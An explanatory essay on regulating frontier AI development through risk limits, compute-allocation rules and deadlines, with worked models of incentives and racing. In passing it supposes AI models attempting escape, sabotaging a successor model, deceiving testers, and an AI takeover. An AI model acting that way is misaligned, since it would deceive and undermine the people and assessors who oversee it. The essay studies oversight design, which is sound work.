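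This answers the accusation of bad faith well, but sincere people can also write rules that happen to suit them. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wasn't sure it would be better than passing nothing. Amodei now says a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The draft suggests a company might try to capture regulation by making it weak, which is a different worry from the one Sacks raises.

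Sacks would rather rely on product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Under liability, nobody needs permission in advance, so there is no queue and no licence for an incumbent to monopolise. But it works only if the responsible company can pay and the victims survive to sue. A developer worth $1 trillion that causes $2 trillion of damage can pay for at most half of it, and human extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Liability is sensible for ordinary harms, but large training runs probably need a check beforehand.

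### A limit of 1% a month

Tests, security standards and safety cases are all proxies for what people want to control, the chance of a disaster. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests regulating that chance directly. Assessors with employee-level access would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require every company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

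If three companies each run a 1% risk of disaster per month, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three get through one month safely is 0.99^3, or about 97%. The chance that they get through *n* months is 0.99^(3*n*), which falls to about 60% after 17 months, so the combined risk of disaster over that period is about 40%.

The group chose the limit with such a total in mind. In its example, AI developed at full speed would take about 18 months to go from fully automating coding to surpassing top human experts at nearly everything. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75%. The group supposes that regulation could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It admits that the limit is "enormously high". US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times that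 hourly rate, and an AI takeover would be incomparably worse than a plane crash.

A monthly limit also controls the rate of risk but not the total. The group thinks that the United States acting alone could gain at most a year or so by slowing down. If that extended the dangerous period from 18 months to 30, three companies running exactly at the 1% limit would reach a combined risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, each would have to stay below roughly 0.57% a month. With four companies at 1%, the combined risk would reach 40% in less than 13 months. A regulator that adopted this idea should probably set a total risk budget first, derive the monthly limits from it, and reduce each company's share when another joins.

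Still, the approach has advantages. A developer could earn more freedom by using a safer but less efficient design, or by paying for better monitoring. Assessors might demand a plan for what happens if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, and evidence that managers would follow it. If a company caught a model trying to sabotage the model's successor, the limit would give it a strong reason to withdraw the model at once, which a cap on compute would not do. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run version the best of the options it proposes, ahead of setting minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, but thinks it would take longer to prepare.

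### Pressure and political abuse

One objection is that the limit rests on opinion. Suppose three assessors with equal weights estimate Alder's monthly risk with the new chips at 0.4%, 0.8% and 2.4%. The average is 1.2%, which is above the 1% limit, so Alder doesn't get the chips. Alder could improve its monitoring until the estimates fell. But it could also spend a month persuading the most worried assessor to lower that estimate to 1.7%, which would bring the average just below 1% without making the system any safer.

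An estimate that is too low is hard to detect from experience. If the assessors agree on 1% and the true risk is 3%, Alder still has a 69% chance of getting through a year without a disaster, and everyone may conclude that the assessors were right. The regulator could instead score them on more common events, such as how many escape attempts they expect in the next quarter. That would identify careless forecasters, though someone who predicts small incidents well may still misjudge the risk of extinction. Assessors might also disagree about what they are estimating, because they could date a takeover from the day a company can no longer switch off its own data centre or from a much later point.

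Developers do put commercial considerations ahead of inconclusive safety assessments. According to 80,000 Hours, testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Nothing obliged OpenAI to wait. A binding limit would have given the testers' doubts more weight, but also given OpenAI more reason to dispute those doubts. Assessors would be better protected if a regulator assigned and paid them, and if they could not take a job with the developer for some years afterwards.

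A government could also distort the result through its choice of weights. In the same example, cutting the worried assessor's weight from a third to a fifth and splitting the rest equally between the others lowers the average from 1.2% to 0.96%, although nobody has changed an estimate. The AI Futures Project would use the same weights for every company, which makes favouritism harder, but a government could still choose weights that suit a particular company. The project concedes that this approach is more vulnerable to a malicious government than a limit on compute is. A company might bribe officials under either system, but it is very hard to prove that a judgement about risk is biased, while an auditor can check a compute limit by counting chips.

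American officials already have discretion of this kind. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiation, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The paper cites two legal scholars who consider such presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. A court or a journalist could at least examine a published estimate with reasons. Amodei's June framework tries to narrow the discretion further by limiting the power to block models to four risks and adding safeguards against political favouritism, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026).

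The objection is therefore strong if a risk estimate decides everything, but weaker if the estimate works within firmer limits. A statute could cap the number of operations in any run, and no estimate could raise the cap. Below it, assessors would decide whether Alder received its chips, and Alder could appeal against a refusal to a court that saw the individual estimates and their weights. The firmer safeguard should guard against corrupt approvals because the harm they cause might be irreversible, whereas Alder could recover from an unfair refusal with some losses.

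## Rules on how developers divide their compute

A government could also let Alder keep all its chips but restrict what it does with them. Developers divide their compute among serving customers, making models safer, and making models more capable, which is called capability research. A limit on capability research would slow a developer down without requiring anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe. However, someone would have to decide which work counts as capability research, and that may be nearly as hard.

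### From a pause to minimum shares

The AI Futures Project proposed such limits in August 2026, alongside its cap on monthly risk. The simplest is a temporary pause in which developers may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle, so nobody could train a frontier model. The group thinks the government could impose a pause with almost no preparation, but sees it as a stopgap. Developers might stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could still find ways to make inference more efficient.

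The next step would allow some training. At least 70% of a developer's compute would serve outside customers, and at least 25% would go to safety research that the developer publishes or to safety nonprofits. That would leave up to 5% for capability research. Auditors with extensive internal access would check the percentages, and the government would adjust them depending on how fast models were improving.

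Alder now uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chips for customers and 40,000 for everything else. Under the minimum shares, it would have to give customers another 10,000 and devote 25,000 to published safety research, which would cost about $1.6 billion a year at the late-November price for B300s. That would leave 5,000 chips for capability research. A training run of 10^26 operations, which takes 72 days on 40,000 of Alder's chips, would take 579 days on 5,000.

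The allowance grows with Alder's total, though. If Alder bought 100,000 more chips, it could use 10,000 for capability research, and with 800,000 in total it would be back at 40,000. It would reach that total in 18 months if its compute doubled every six months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on total research compute instead. Buying more chips wouldn't raise a cap set in chips, but a regulator would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. A percentage does at least require Alder, for every chip it adds to capability research, to find customers for 14 more and do safety research on another five.

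A constant percentage also slows development at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project expects most of the extra time to come while models are still relatively weak, although slowing down matters most once AI is doing much of the research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would wait for that stage. It proposes risk thresholds for automated AI research, and only a developer that crossed one would face incentives to move resources into customer use or safety work. This avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but it requires the same contested measurements as any other capability threshold.

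### Publication in place of a dividing line

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capability research. Companies know much more about their own projects than a regulator does, and most projects involve both kinds of research. For example, if Alder teaches a model to notice its own mistakes, the model becomes safer and also better at programming.

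The group would therefore have auditors check that Alder publishes its code and results, so the auditors wouldn't need to classify the research. If Alder used $100 million of its safety compute to find a faster way to train models, it would pay the whole bill and its competitors could read the result for free. Alder would do better to use its own 5% for such work, since it can keep those results secret, and use the published share for research it doesn't mind giving away.

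This incentive is real but weaker than it looks, because Alder has to spend 25% of its compute, worth $100 million, on published work whichever project it chooses. Publication removes the competitive advantage that is probably the main reason to do capability research in secret, but Alder can still benefit from the research itself. A discovery that makes every company's models cheaper to run might help Alder more than a discovery about safety, even after its competitors have copied it.

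If Alder had to publish everything, it might keep its best models and code out of its safety experiments, and so learn less about the systems it sells. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. It would first set the minimum share of compute for safety at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used it all for capability research, and raise it towards 25% once the exceptions worked.

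In modelling the full scheme, the group assumed that the published research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research. That would make Alder's effective allowance 10%, twice the official figure. The group also considers an alternative without publication competitive. Under that alternative, auditors check that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from any capability insights.

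### Dean and Larsen's accounting scheme

Any rule on how developers divide their compute depends on knowing where the compute goes. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that the same is true of nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research short of switching off the chips, because a company could do the forbidden work on chips nobody is monitoring. Lifland includes even limits that delay a company's own use of its newest models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how compute use could be accounted for.

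First, the company logs every job. Each entry records the hours of chip time, the type of chip, and who ran the job. Entries for research jobs also include the code and data, and links to any AI agents or further jobs that the job started. Entries for inference jobs include the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output later feeds into training. The log includes a transcript unless the customer's contract forbids the company from keeping one, so auditors will need another way to check some customer work.

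The company then converts its chips into a common unit, because chips differ so much in performance. If Alder ran capability research on 10,000 B300s and served customers with 10,000 H100s, capability research would use half the chips but about 77% of their combined processing performance. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs, and any work that improves capabilities at all counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The company estimates its idle compute separately, including spare chips and new ones it hasn't started using.

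Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an example company before and after it moves compute away from capability research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
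| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together are the company's capability share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Customers get most of the difference.

In the third step, the company publishes its figures, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, conversion rates and estimated errors. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it classed as non-capability work. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that companies file under California's SB 53, and later move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They expect executives who could be punished for a false figure to check it carefully themselves.

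Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger audits could keep the error around 6% even under that pressure.

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable.

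### What developers report spending on safety

OpenAI and Anthropic have given only a few figures that could be compared with a 25% minimum. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's figure that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Gan also calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27 to 38% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. If all the rest went to research, safety would have received roughly 4% of the total that week. A 25% minimum would be about six times as much, although Anthropic may not define safety research as an auditor would.

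OpenAI's best-known figure comes from its 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. The pledge doesn't show how much compute the company used for this work. It also covers a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share of the company's compute as the total grows. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, 20% of its 2023 total would be only 2.5% of its total in 2026.

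Alder might also struggle to use a sixfold increase well. Live monitoring and some safety research need a lot of compute, but Alder would have to find people with enough good ideas to use 25,000 chips. This is another reason to start with a low minimum.

### Who should give up the compute

Extra safety compute has to come from either customers or capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two in a mathematical model of one developer. It covers the 18 months at full speed from the AI Futures Project's risk example, between automated coding and AI that surpasses top experts. The developer starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. The pace of progress is

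pace = φ × √(*x* × *K*)

where *x* is the share of compute in capability research, *K* is the developer's total compute and φ is the productivity of its current model as a researcher. In the baseline, *K* doubles every six months and φ rises tenfold over the whole period. The square root means that halving the research share reduces the pace to about 71%, not 50%.

The delay is even smaller because compute keeps growing. Research capacity, the square root of compute, doubles every 12 months, so a developer that would finish in 18 months at full speed needs to accumulate 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83, units of it. Halving the share of compute spent on research divides capacity by √2, so the developer instead finishes when 2^(*t*/12) − 1 equals 1.83 × √2. This gives *t* = 22.1 months, a delay of about four months.

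With the AI Futures Project's shares, the same formula implies that cutting capability research from 50% to 5% would delay the end by about 15 months. If published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% would, the delay falls to about 10 months. Gan caps the delay at 12 months, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up, so whether the rule is acceptable could depend on how much safety research helps capabilities.

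Because of these diminishing returns, a limit does less harm to the country that imposes it. Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so American companies that gave up a large share of their compute would fall back less than one might expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow American work. It concludes that restrictions would use up part of the US lead but probably not all of it. However, a limit that slows developers only a little also gives them little extra time for safety work.

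In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the monthly hazard of losing control of AI by *e*^−*S*. Half of this learning happens without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

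If the extra compute comes from customers, better models arrive on schedule but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, safety knowledge has more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capability research ends. Gan finds that taking compute from customers does less harm if they will receive more than 63.5% of compute afterwards. Below that threshold, some should come from capability research as well.

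Anthropic's statements support both possibilities. It describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded supply, which suggests that customers could use the released chips. But it also warns that if its needs change, it may hold infrastructure poorly suited to them. In the model, customers' share rises to 95% if all the released chips can serve them and stays at 45% if none can.

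In the main scenario, customers may lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period. Their share of compute could fall from 45% to about 35%, which would raise the safety share to nearly 15%. Spending more of that safety compute early reduces the probability of disaster from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was smaller. No rule that Gan tested, including those that also cut capability research, lowered the probability by even one more percentage point.

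This seems to contradict Dean and Larsen, who take compute from capability research and give most of it to customers. But Gan's answer depends heavily on the starting shares. It reverses if capability research begins with more than 64% of compute, and Dean and Larsen's example company starts with 64 to 66%. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 62 to 73% of its compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, though not all of that is capability research. Permitting a larger loss of services also favours cutting research. Gan's model therefore offers little reason to spare capability research at a developer that already gives customers a small share of its compute.

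The probabilities are much less certain. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example and fits the effect of safety research to another of the project's judgements. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, and that a regulator can observe and enforce every share. The comparison between sources is therefore more useful than the drop to 51%.

The AI Futures Project's plan to start with 5% and work up is compatible with Gan's advice to devote compute to safety early, if the trial comes before the dangerous period. The group recommends piloting a safety minimum of 5 to 20% now. If auditors solved the practical problems before AI automated coding, developers could put a large share of compute into safety from the start of that period.

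### Compute stored up during the rule

A developer under these rules keeps its chips and continues to buy more, so it can return them to capability research as soon as the rules lapse. The AI Futures Project calls this unused potential "dry tinder".

Suppose a new government abolishes the rule after it has delayed Alder by 12 months. If Alder's compute doubles every six months, it now has four times as much compute as it would otherwise have had at the same level of capability. In Gan's model, Alder's research then goes twice as fast, and work that would have taken the next 12 months takes about seven. Alder recovers about five of the 12 months, probably during the most dangerous stage, when the AI Futures Project most wants developers to go slowly.

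The group considers this mainly a problem for long international agreements, and has proposed that countries in such agreements be able to destroy each other's compute. A shorter domestic rule would lead to a smaller stockpile, but even a one-year delay can be partly undone, as Alder's is.

Slower progress might also lead developers to buy less compute. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that AI progress brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more spending. A training ban that made AI less exciting to investors could therefore shrink the stockpile. Minimum shares would probably shrink it less, because developers could sell the diverted compute to customers, and much of the compute they will use in the next year is already under contract.

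Contracts with those customers would at least slow the switch back. The government could also phase out the rule, for example by allowing capability research another five percentage points of a developer's compute each quarter, but a government that wants to abolish the rule may not be willing to do so.

The extra time would still have been worthwhile if developers had used it to learn how to control stronger models. In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge keeps its full value as capabilities rise. If methods developed on weaker models stop working on stronger ones, Alder would enter the fast stage with much less protection than it would have in the baseline.

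### Relabelling capability research

Once only 5,000 of Alder's chips are available for capability research, its engineers will start to argue that their projects have safety benefits, and many of them will believe it. Dean and Larsen warn that work can be misclassified without deliberate deception. They have the same worry about capability work that is done on outside compute and left out of the accounts.

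Alder could also get around the rules by selling inference to a friendly company that used it to generate training data, then buying the data back. The chips would count as serving an outside customer even though they were helping to build Alder's next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data. It thinks protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the compute shares if penalties were harsh, but would prefer to have auditors as well.

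The sample of 30 projects would catch large frauds quickly. If 10% of the compute that Alder classed as non-capability work were really capability research, a sample drawn in proportion to compute would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the figure were 2%, the chance would be only about 45% for a single sample, but about 97% over six fortnightly samples. A reader must still recognise the project as capability research from a description that Alder writes.

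Dean and Larsen's strict definition makes relabelling harder, because a project that improves capabilities counts against the limit even if it also benefits safety. But that would include Alder's work on models that notice their own mistakes. Alder might then drop some of its most useful safety research because that research also improves the model. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, Alder could count that work towards its safety minimum if it published the results.

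Relabelling matters more when the limit is low. If the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect is a share of all compute, it is 6,000 of Alder's 100,000 chips. With a 20% limit, Alder might really be using 26% for capability research, which is still far below the 66% in their example. With a 5% limit, it could be using 11%, more than double its allowance, without an auditor being able to prove it. A regulator should therefore probably begin with a limit of 15 or 20% and tighten it only as the audits improve.

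## Why a deadline can reward rushed work

A deadline for meeting a safety condition can lead a developer to finish its safety work sooner, but it can also make an unfinished system worth submitting. Which happens depends largely on what the developer loses by missing the deadline.

### Four clocks

A passing deadline, such as 30 June 2027 in the contract described earlier, is the last day on which Alder can meet its milestone. It mainly changes Alder's behaviour. If the safety case still has gaps on 29 June, Alder can submit it anyway and hope it passes, or give up the chips.

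A review deadline limits how long the assessor may take, say to 60 days. An assessor who is running late will probably skip the slowest tests, or ask Alder for another document if that restarts the 60 days. But an assessor with no deadline can keep Alder waiting indefinitely, and may well do so, because people usually blame assessors more for a disaster than for a delay.

An expiry date ends a lease or an offer whether or not Alder has finished its safety work. If the provider gives 90 days' notice on its chips, Alder has to start a 60-day training run within 30 days to finish it before the notice runs out. That leaves too little time for a six-week round of safety tests before the run. The provider can also ask a high price for an extension.

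An effective date is the day a new rule begins to apply. Suppose a law requires a safety case for every large training run that starts on or after 1 July 2027. Alder then has a reason to start its run on 28 June with whatever code it has. It would be rushing to avoid the milestone rather than to meet it, and a stricter milestone would give it more reason to rush. Lawmakers can remove most of this incentive by also applying the rule to runs already in progress.

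A deadline for developers can also make a deadline for assessors more harmful. If five developers share a passing deadline, those that aren't ready will tend to submit in the last few days. The assessors then have to review five safety cases in the same 60 days, so a weak one is more likely to get through.

### A model of the last day

A small model shows why a passing deadline can change Alder's choice. All its numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

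Access to the new chips is worth *V* = 100 to Alder. A system that is ready always passes. An unready one passes with probability *q* = 0.3, and if it fails, Alder loses its chance of access and another *L* = 20 in fees, wasted work and reputation. Submitting an unready system is therefore worth

*q* × *V* − (1 − *q*) × *L* = 30 − 14 = 16.

Alder can also keep working. It becomes ready at a rate of λ = 0.25 a month, or after four months on average. The work costs *c* = 2 a month, and Alder discounts later gains by *r* = 0.02 a month. If nothing ever cuts the work short, continuing is worth

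(λ*V* − *c*) / (λ + *r*) = 23 / 0.27, or about 85.

Each month of work brings an expected gain of 25 and costs 2. Dividing these monthly amounts by λ + *r* gives their total until Alder is ready, with later months counting slightly less.

Without a deadline, Alder waits, because waiting is worth 85 and submitting early is worth 16. It would still wait if a failed developer could go back to work and try again, since submitting early would then be worth about 76. With such retries, Alder would submit early only if the loss from a failure were less than about 6.

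If access is lost for good after a set date, Alder can no longer choose the option worth 85 on that date. If it is still unready, it can submit for an expected 16 or do nothing and get 0, so it submits. It won't submit an unready system earlier, because it can always do so on the last day and might become ready in the meantime. With a deadline six months away, there is a 22% chance that Alder is still unready on the last day and, if so, a 30% chance that its system passes. If many developers were in Alder's position, about 8% of the systems that received access would be unready.

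One way to stop the rush is to make the review more accurate. Submitting an unready system has a negative expected value when *q* is below *L* / (*V* + *L*), which is about 17%. A review deadline can make the review less accurate by hurrying the assessor. If a careful assessor would pass 15% of unready systems and a hurried one would pass 30%, the hurry raises the expected value of a premature submission from −2 to 16. Alder can also raise *q* by spending its last weeks making its system look good in the tests instead of making it safer.

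Another way to end the rush is to increase the penalty for failure, *L*. With *q* at 0.3, the rush ends once *L* exceeds *qV* / (1 − *q*), or about 43. But the penalty has to grow with the value of access, *V*. If access were worth 1,000 and failure still carried a penalty of 20, the assessor would have to catch more than 98% of unready systems to prevent rushing. A fixed fine that deters a small company would therefore do almost nothing to deter a frontier developer.

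An extension also works if Alder expects to get one. The table shows the value of waiting when Alder is certain of an extension, and the lowest chance of an extension at which Alder would still rather wait than submit. In every row but the last, Alder submits whatever it has when the extra time runs out.

| Extension | Value of waiting | Lowest chance at which Alder waits | Chance Alder is still unready at the end |
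|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 32 | 49% | 78% |
| Three months | 54 | 29% | 47% |
| Six months | 71 | 22% | 22% |
| No end date | 85 | 19% | None, eventually |

A fixed extension therefore postpones rushed work and makes it less likely, but the temptation to rush returns at the new deadline, and only an open-ended extension removes it.

### What deadlines are for

The model understates the case for deadlines because it assumes that Alder always works steadily without one. Real developers have other things to do. The case for a deadline is strongest when the developer already has its chips and has only promised to improve something, such as the monitors that watch its agents, because it then earns the same whether or not it finishes the work and saves 2 a month by not doing it.

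A deadline may speed up even a developer that wants to finish. Suppose Alder can double its rate of progress to 0.5 a month by borrowing engineers from other projects, which raises its costs from 2 to 8 a month. Without a deadline, this isn't worth the money, because the faster plan is worth about 81 and the slower one 85. With a deadline six months away, Alder switches to the faster plan for the last five months, and the chance that it isn't ready at the deadline falls from 22% to about 6%. If premature submissions were no longer worthwhile, Alder would switch about two weeks earlier, because it couldn't fall back on that gamble. Most of the benefit of a deadline therefore doesn't depend on the possibility of submitting prematurely.

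Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts for research. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, consider a sponsor who pays an expert to complete a project but cannot see whether the expert is working or spending the money on something else. In the simplest version the project needs one breakthrough, which everyone can see when it comes. If both sides behaved perfectly, the sponsor would never cancel. Because the expert may not, the sponsor sets a deadline of

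*T* = (1/λ) × ln((λ*V* − *c*) / φ),

where *V* is now the project's value to the sponsor, *c* is what the sponsor pays each month and φ is what the expert gains each month by diverting the money. With the numbers used for Alder and φ = 2, the best deadline is a little under ten months. With φ = 1 it is twelve and a half months, and as φ approaches zero the deadline recedes to infinity. The sponsor accepts a real loss here. At φ = 2, about 9% of projects end that would have succeeded with more time.

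The fit with compute is imperfect because Alder pays for its own safety work. For Alder, φ would be what it gains by quietly moving its safety staff to capability research. A provider or regulator has good reason to set a deadline if that gain is large, but when it is small, a deadline mostly adds risk.

Deadlines work less well when a project needs two breakthroughs in a row. Alder might have to find out why its model deceives testers before it can work on a fix. If each step has a breakthrough rate of 0.25 a month, a developer with one month left and one step to go has a 22% chance of finishing in time. With both steps to go, the chance is under 3%. Green and Taylor show that an expert in this position "runs out of steam" and stops working before the deadline.

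Setting an earlier deadline for the first step solves this problem if the sponsor can see whether the expert has completed it. If the sponsor has to take the expert's word for it, the expert will claim success just before the deadline and then stop working. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports, most often about estimates and status. A safety milestone based on Alder's own progress reports would encourage the same behaviour.

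Their best contract has a soft deadline instead. The sponsor guarantees funding up to a certain date and then asks whether the first step is done. An expert who says yes gets a fairly short, hard deadline for the rest. An expert who says no goes on probation, during which the sponsor may cancel at any moment, with the risk held constant, until the expert reports progress. Lying is unattractive because an expert with two steps left would probably miss the hard deadline, and an honest expert on probation still has a reason to work. The sponsor also does better if filing a report is slightly burdensome for the expert.

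In Green and Taylor's model, nobody can fake the finished project. This result depends on that condition, and safety milestones don't meet it. In Alder's case, an unready system passes 30% of the time, so a short, hard deadline for the last step would bring back the gamble that the soft deadline was meant to avoid. Green and Taylor mention a model by Varas that is closer to Alder's situation, because the expert can finish sooner by lowering the quality of the work. A hard deadline is not optimal in that model. Random cancellation can be optimal, but only if the expert is sufficiently more impatient than the sponsor.

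Time pressure can also change which methods a developer tries. *Execution v Training* compares solving a problem directly, which takes one breakthrough, with a route that takes two. The direct route becomes more attractive as time runs short. For Alder, the direct route might be to patch the behaviour the assessor complained about, with breakthroughs arriving at a rate of 0.25 a month. The longer route might be to build a general tool for finding such behaviour and then use it, at a rate of 0.6 a month for each step. The longer route is faster on average, and with six months left it succeeds 87% of the time, against 78% for the patch. With one month left, it succeeds 12% of the time, against 22% for the patch. A developer near its deadline will therefore choose the patch, which is likely to be less useful safety work.

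All these results assume that the sponsor enforces the deadline. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study projects with late setbacks, where the sponsor's best plan is to decide at random whether to cancel or extend. A sponsor that can't commit to this gives the contractor more time. A provider that earns billions from Alder would be in a similar position on 1 July. If Alder expects the provider to give in, it won't cut corners to meet the deadline, but it won't work faster on safety either.

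### Colleagues and rivals

In software companies, the penalty for missing a deadline usually falls on individuals. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), by Robert Austin of Harvard Business School, models programmers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, explains the choice facing two programmers with impossible deadlines. Each can ask for more time and look bad, or deliver poor work on time and risk a smaller or later penalty if the flaws are found. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each is tempted to cut corners, although both would be better off if neither did.

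Managers often respond by adding some slack to every schedule. Austin shows that this doesn't always preserve quality. According to AgileConnection's *Will Tighter Deadlines Improve Software Quality?*, he recommends tighter deadlines instead, presumably because nobody looks bad for asking for more time if nearly everyone has to ask.

This argument would not apply to a final deadline for compute. Cutting Alder's time from six months to three, with no extension available, raises the chance that it is unready on the last day from 22% to 47%. Austin's programmers can admit that they are late and still finish the job. If Alder could do the same, the consequences of admitting it would matter more than the date itself. Those consequences could be serious even if the provider charged nothing for an extension, because investors might read a request for two more months as a sign that the next model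 is in trouble. Researchers also disagree about how people respond to time pressure. *Decision-Making Quality in Software Development* (Lohan, Acton and Conboy, 2014) describes some results in which software teams do better under pressure, and others in which they do better only up to a point and then worse.

A rival can impose a deadline on Alder. If being first matters a great deal, Alder's opportunity ends when a competitor succeeds, and Alder doesn't know when that will be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between *n* teams. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care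 who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team wins 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an additional risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = µ / (*en*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five.

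Information makes the race more dangerous in this model. For two teams with µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own skill, and it is also 67% if each knows both teams' skills. This is an objection to schemes that would have developers publish how they use their compute, since competitors would see the figures too. The objection is weaker if the scheme also limits what developers can do with the information.

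The model leaves out regulators, but one is easy to add. If an assessor could measure *s* and let nobody compete below 0.9, the chance of disaster with five teams would fall from 80% to 10%. A milestone that binds everyone therefore reduces the pressure from rivals, but adding a deadline restores some of it. Staff at the leading companies seem to see the problem similarly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 of them signed a petition in 2026 for an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

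The assumption that one winner takes everything is probably too strong for today's market, where several companies sell similar models and a company that finishes second still has customers. But a smaller prize for coming first would reduce the temptation to skimp on safety without removing it.

### Rent and debt as time pressure

Even a contract with no dates puts Alder under time pressure if Alder has to pay for chips before it has approval to use them. At the late-November price, the rent is about $525 million a month.

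Rent raises the cost of waiting in the model. If access is worth $10 billion to Alder, each unit is $100 million, and the rent raises *c* from 2 to about 7. Continuing to work is then worth about 66 instead of 85, which is still much better than the 16 from submitting now, so rent at this level doesn't by itself make Alder rush. Without a deadline, Alder would submit an unready system only if its total costs exceeded about $2 billion a month.

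The same caution applies to Anthropic, which has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks of rent on its SpaceX lease is about $1.7 billion at the original rate of $1.25 billion a month, and about $4.3 billion at the $3.1 billion a month expected from December. These sums are upper bounds on the rent wasted, because chips that aren't training can serve customers. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A pause that freed chips for customers could even bring in money for a while, if the demand lasted and the chips suited the work.

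The larger cost of a delay may be that the next model goes on sale later. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of that six-month period, but a delay wouldn't lose a quarter of the revenue, because part of the old models' decline must come from customers switching to Anthropic's own newer ones. It would still give customers more time to try a competitor's model. Anthropic's prospectus says that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less careful rivals. It also warns that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

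Debt differs from rent because a borrower can run out of money. If Alder has enough cash for five months and nobody will lend it more, it loses its chance of access when the cash runs out, whatever its contract says. It then faces the same choice as at a written deadline, so it submits whatever work it has done.

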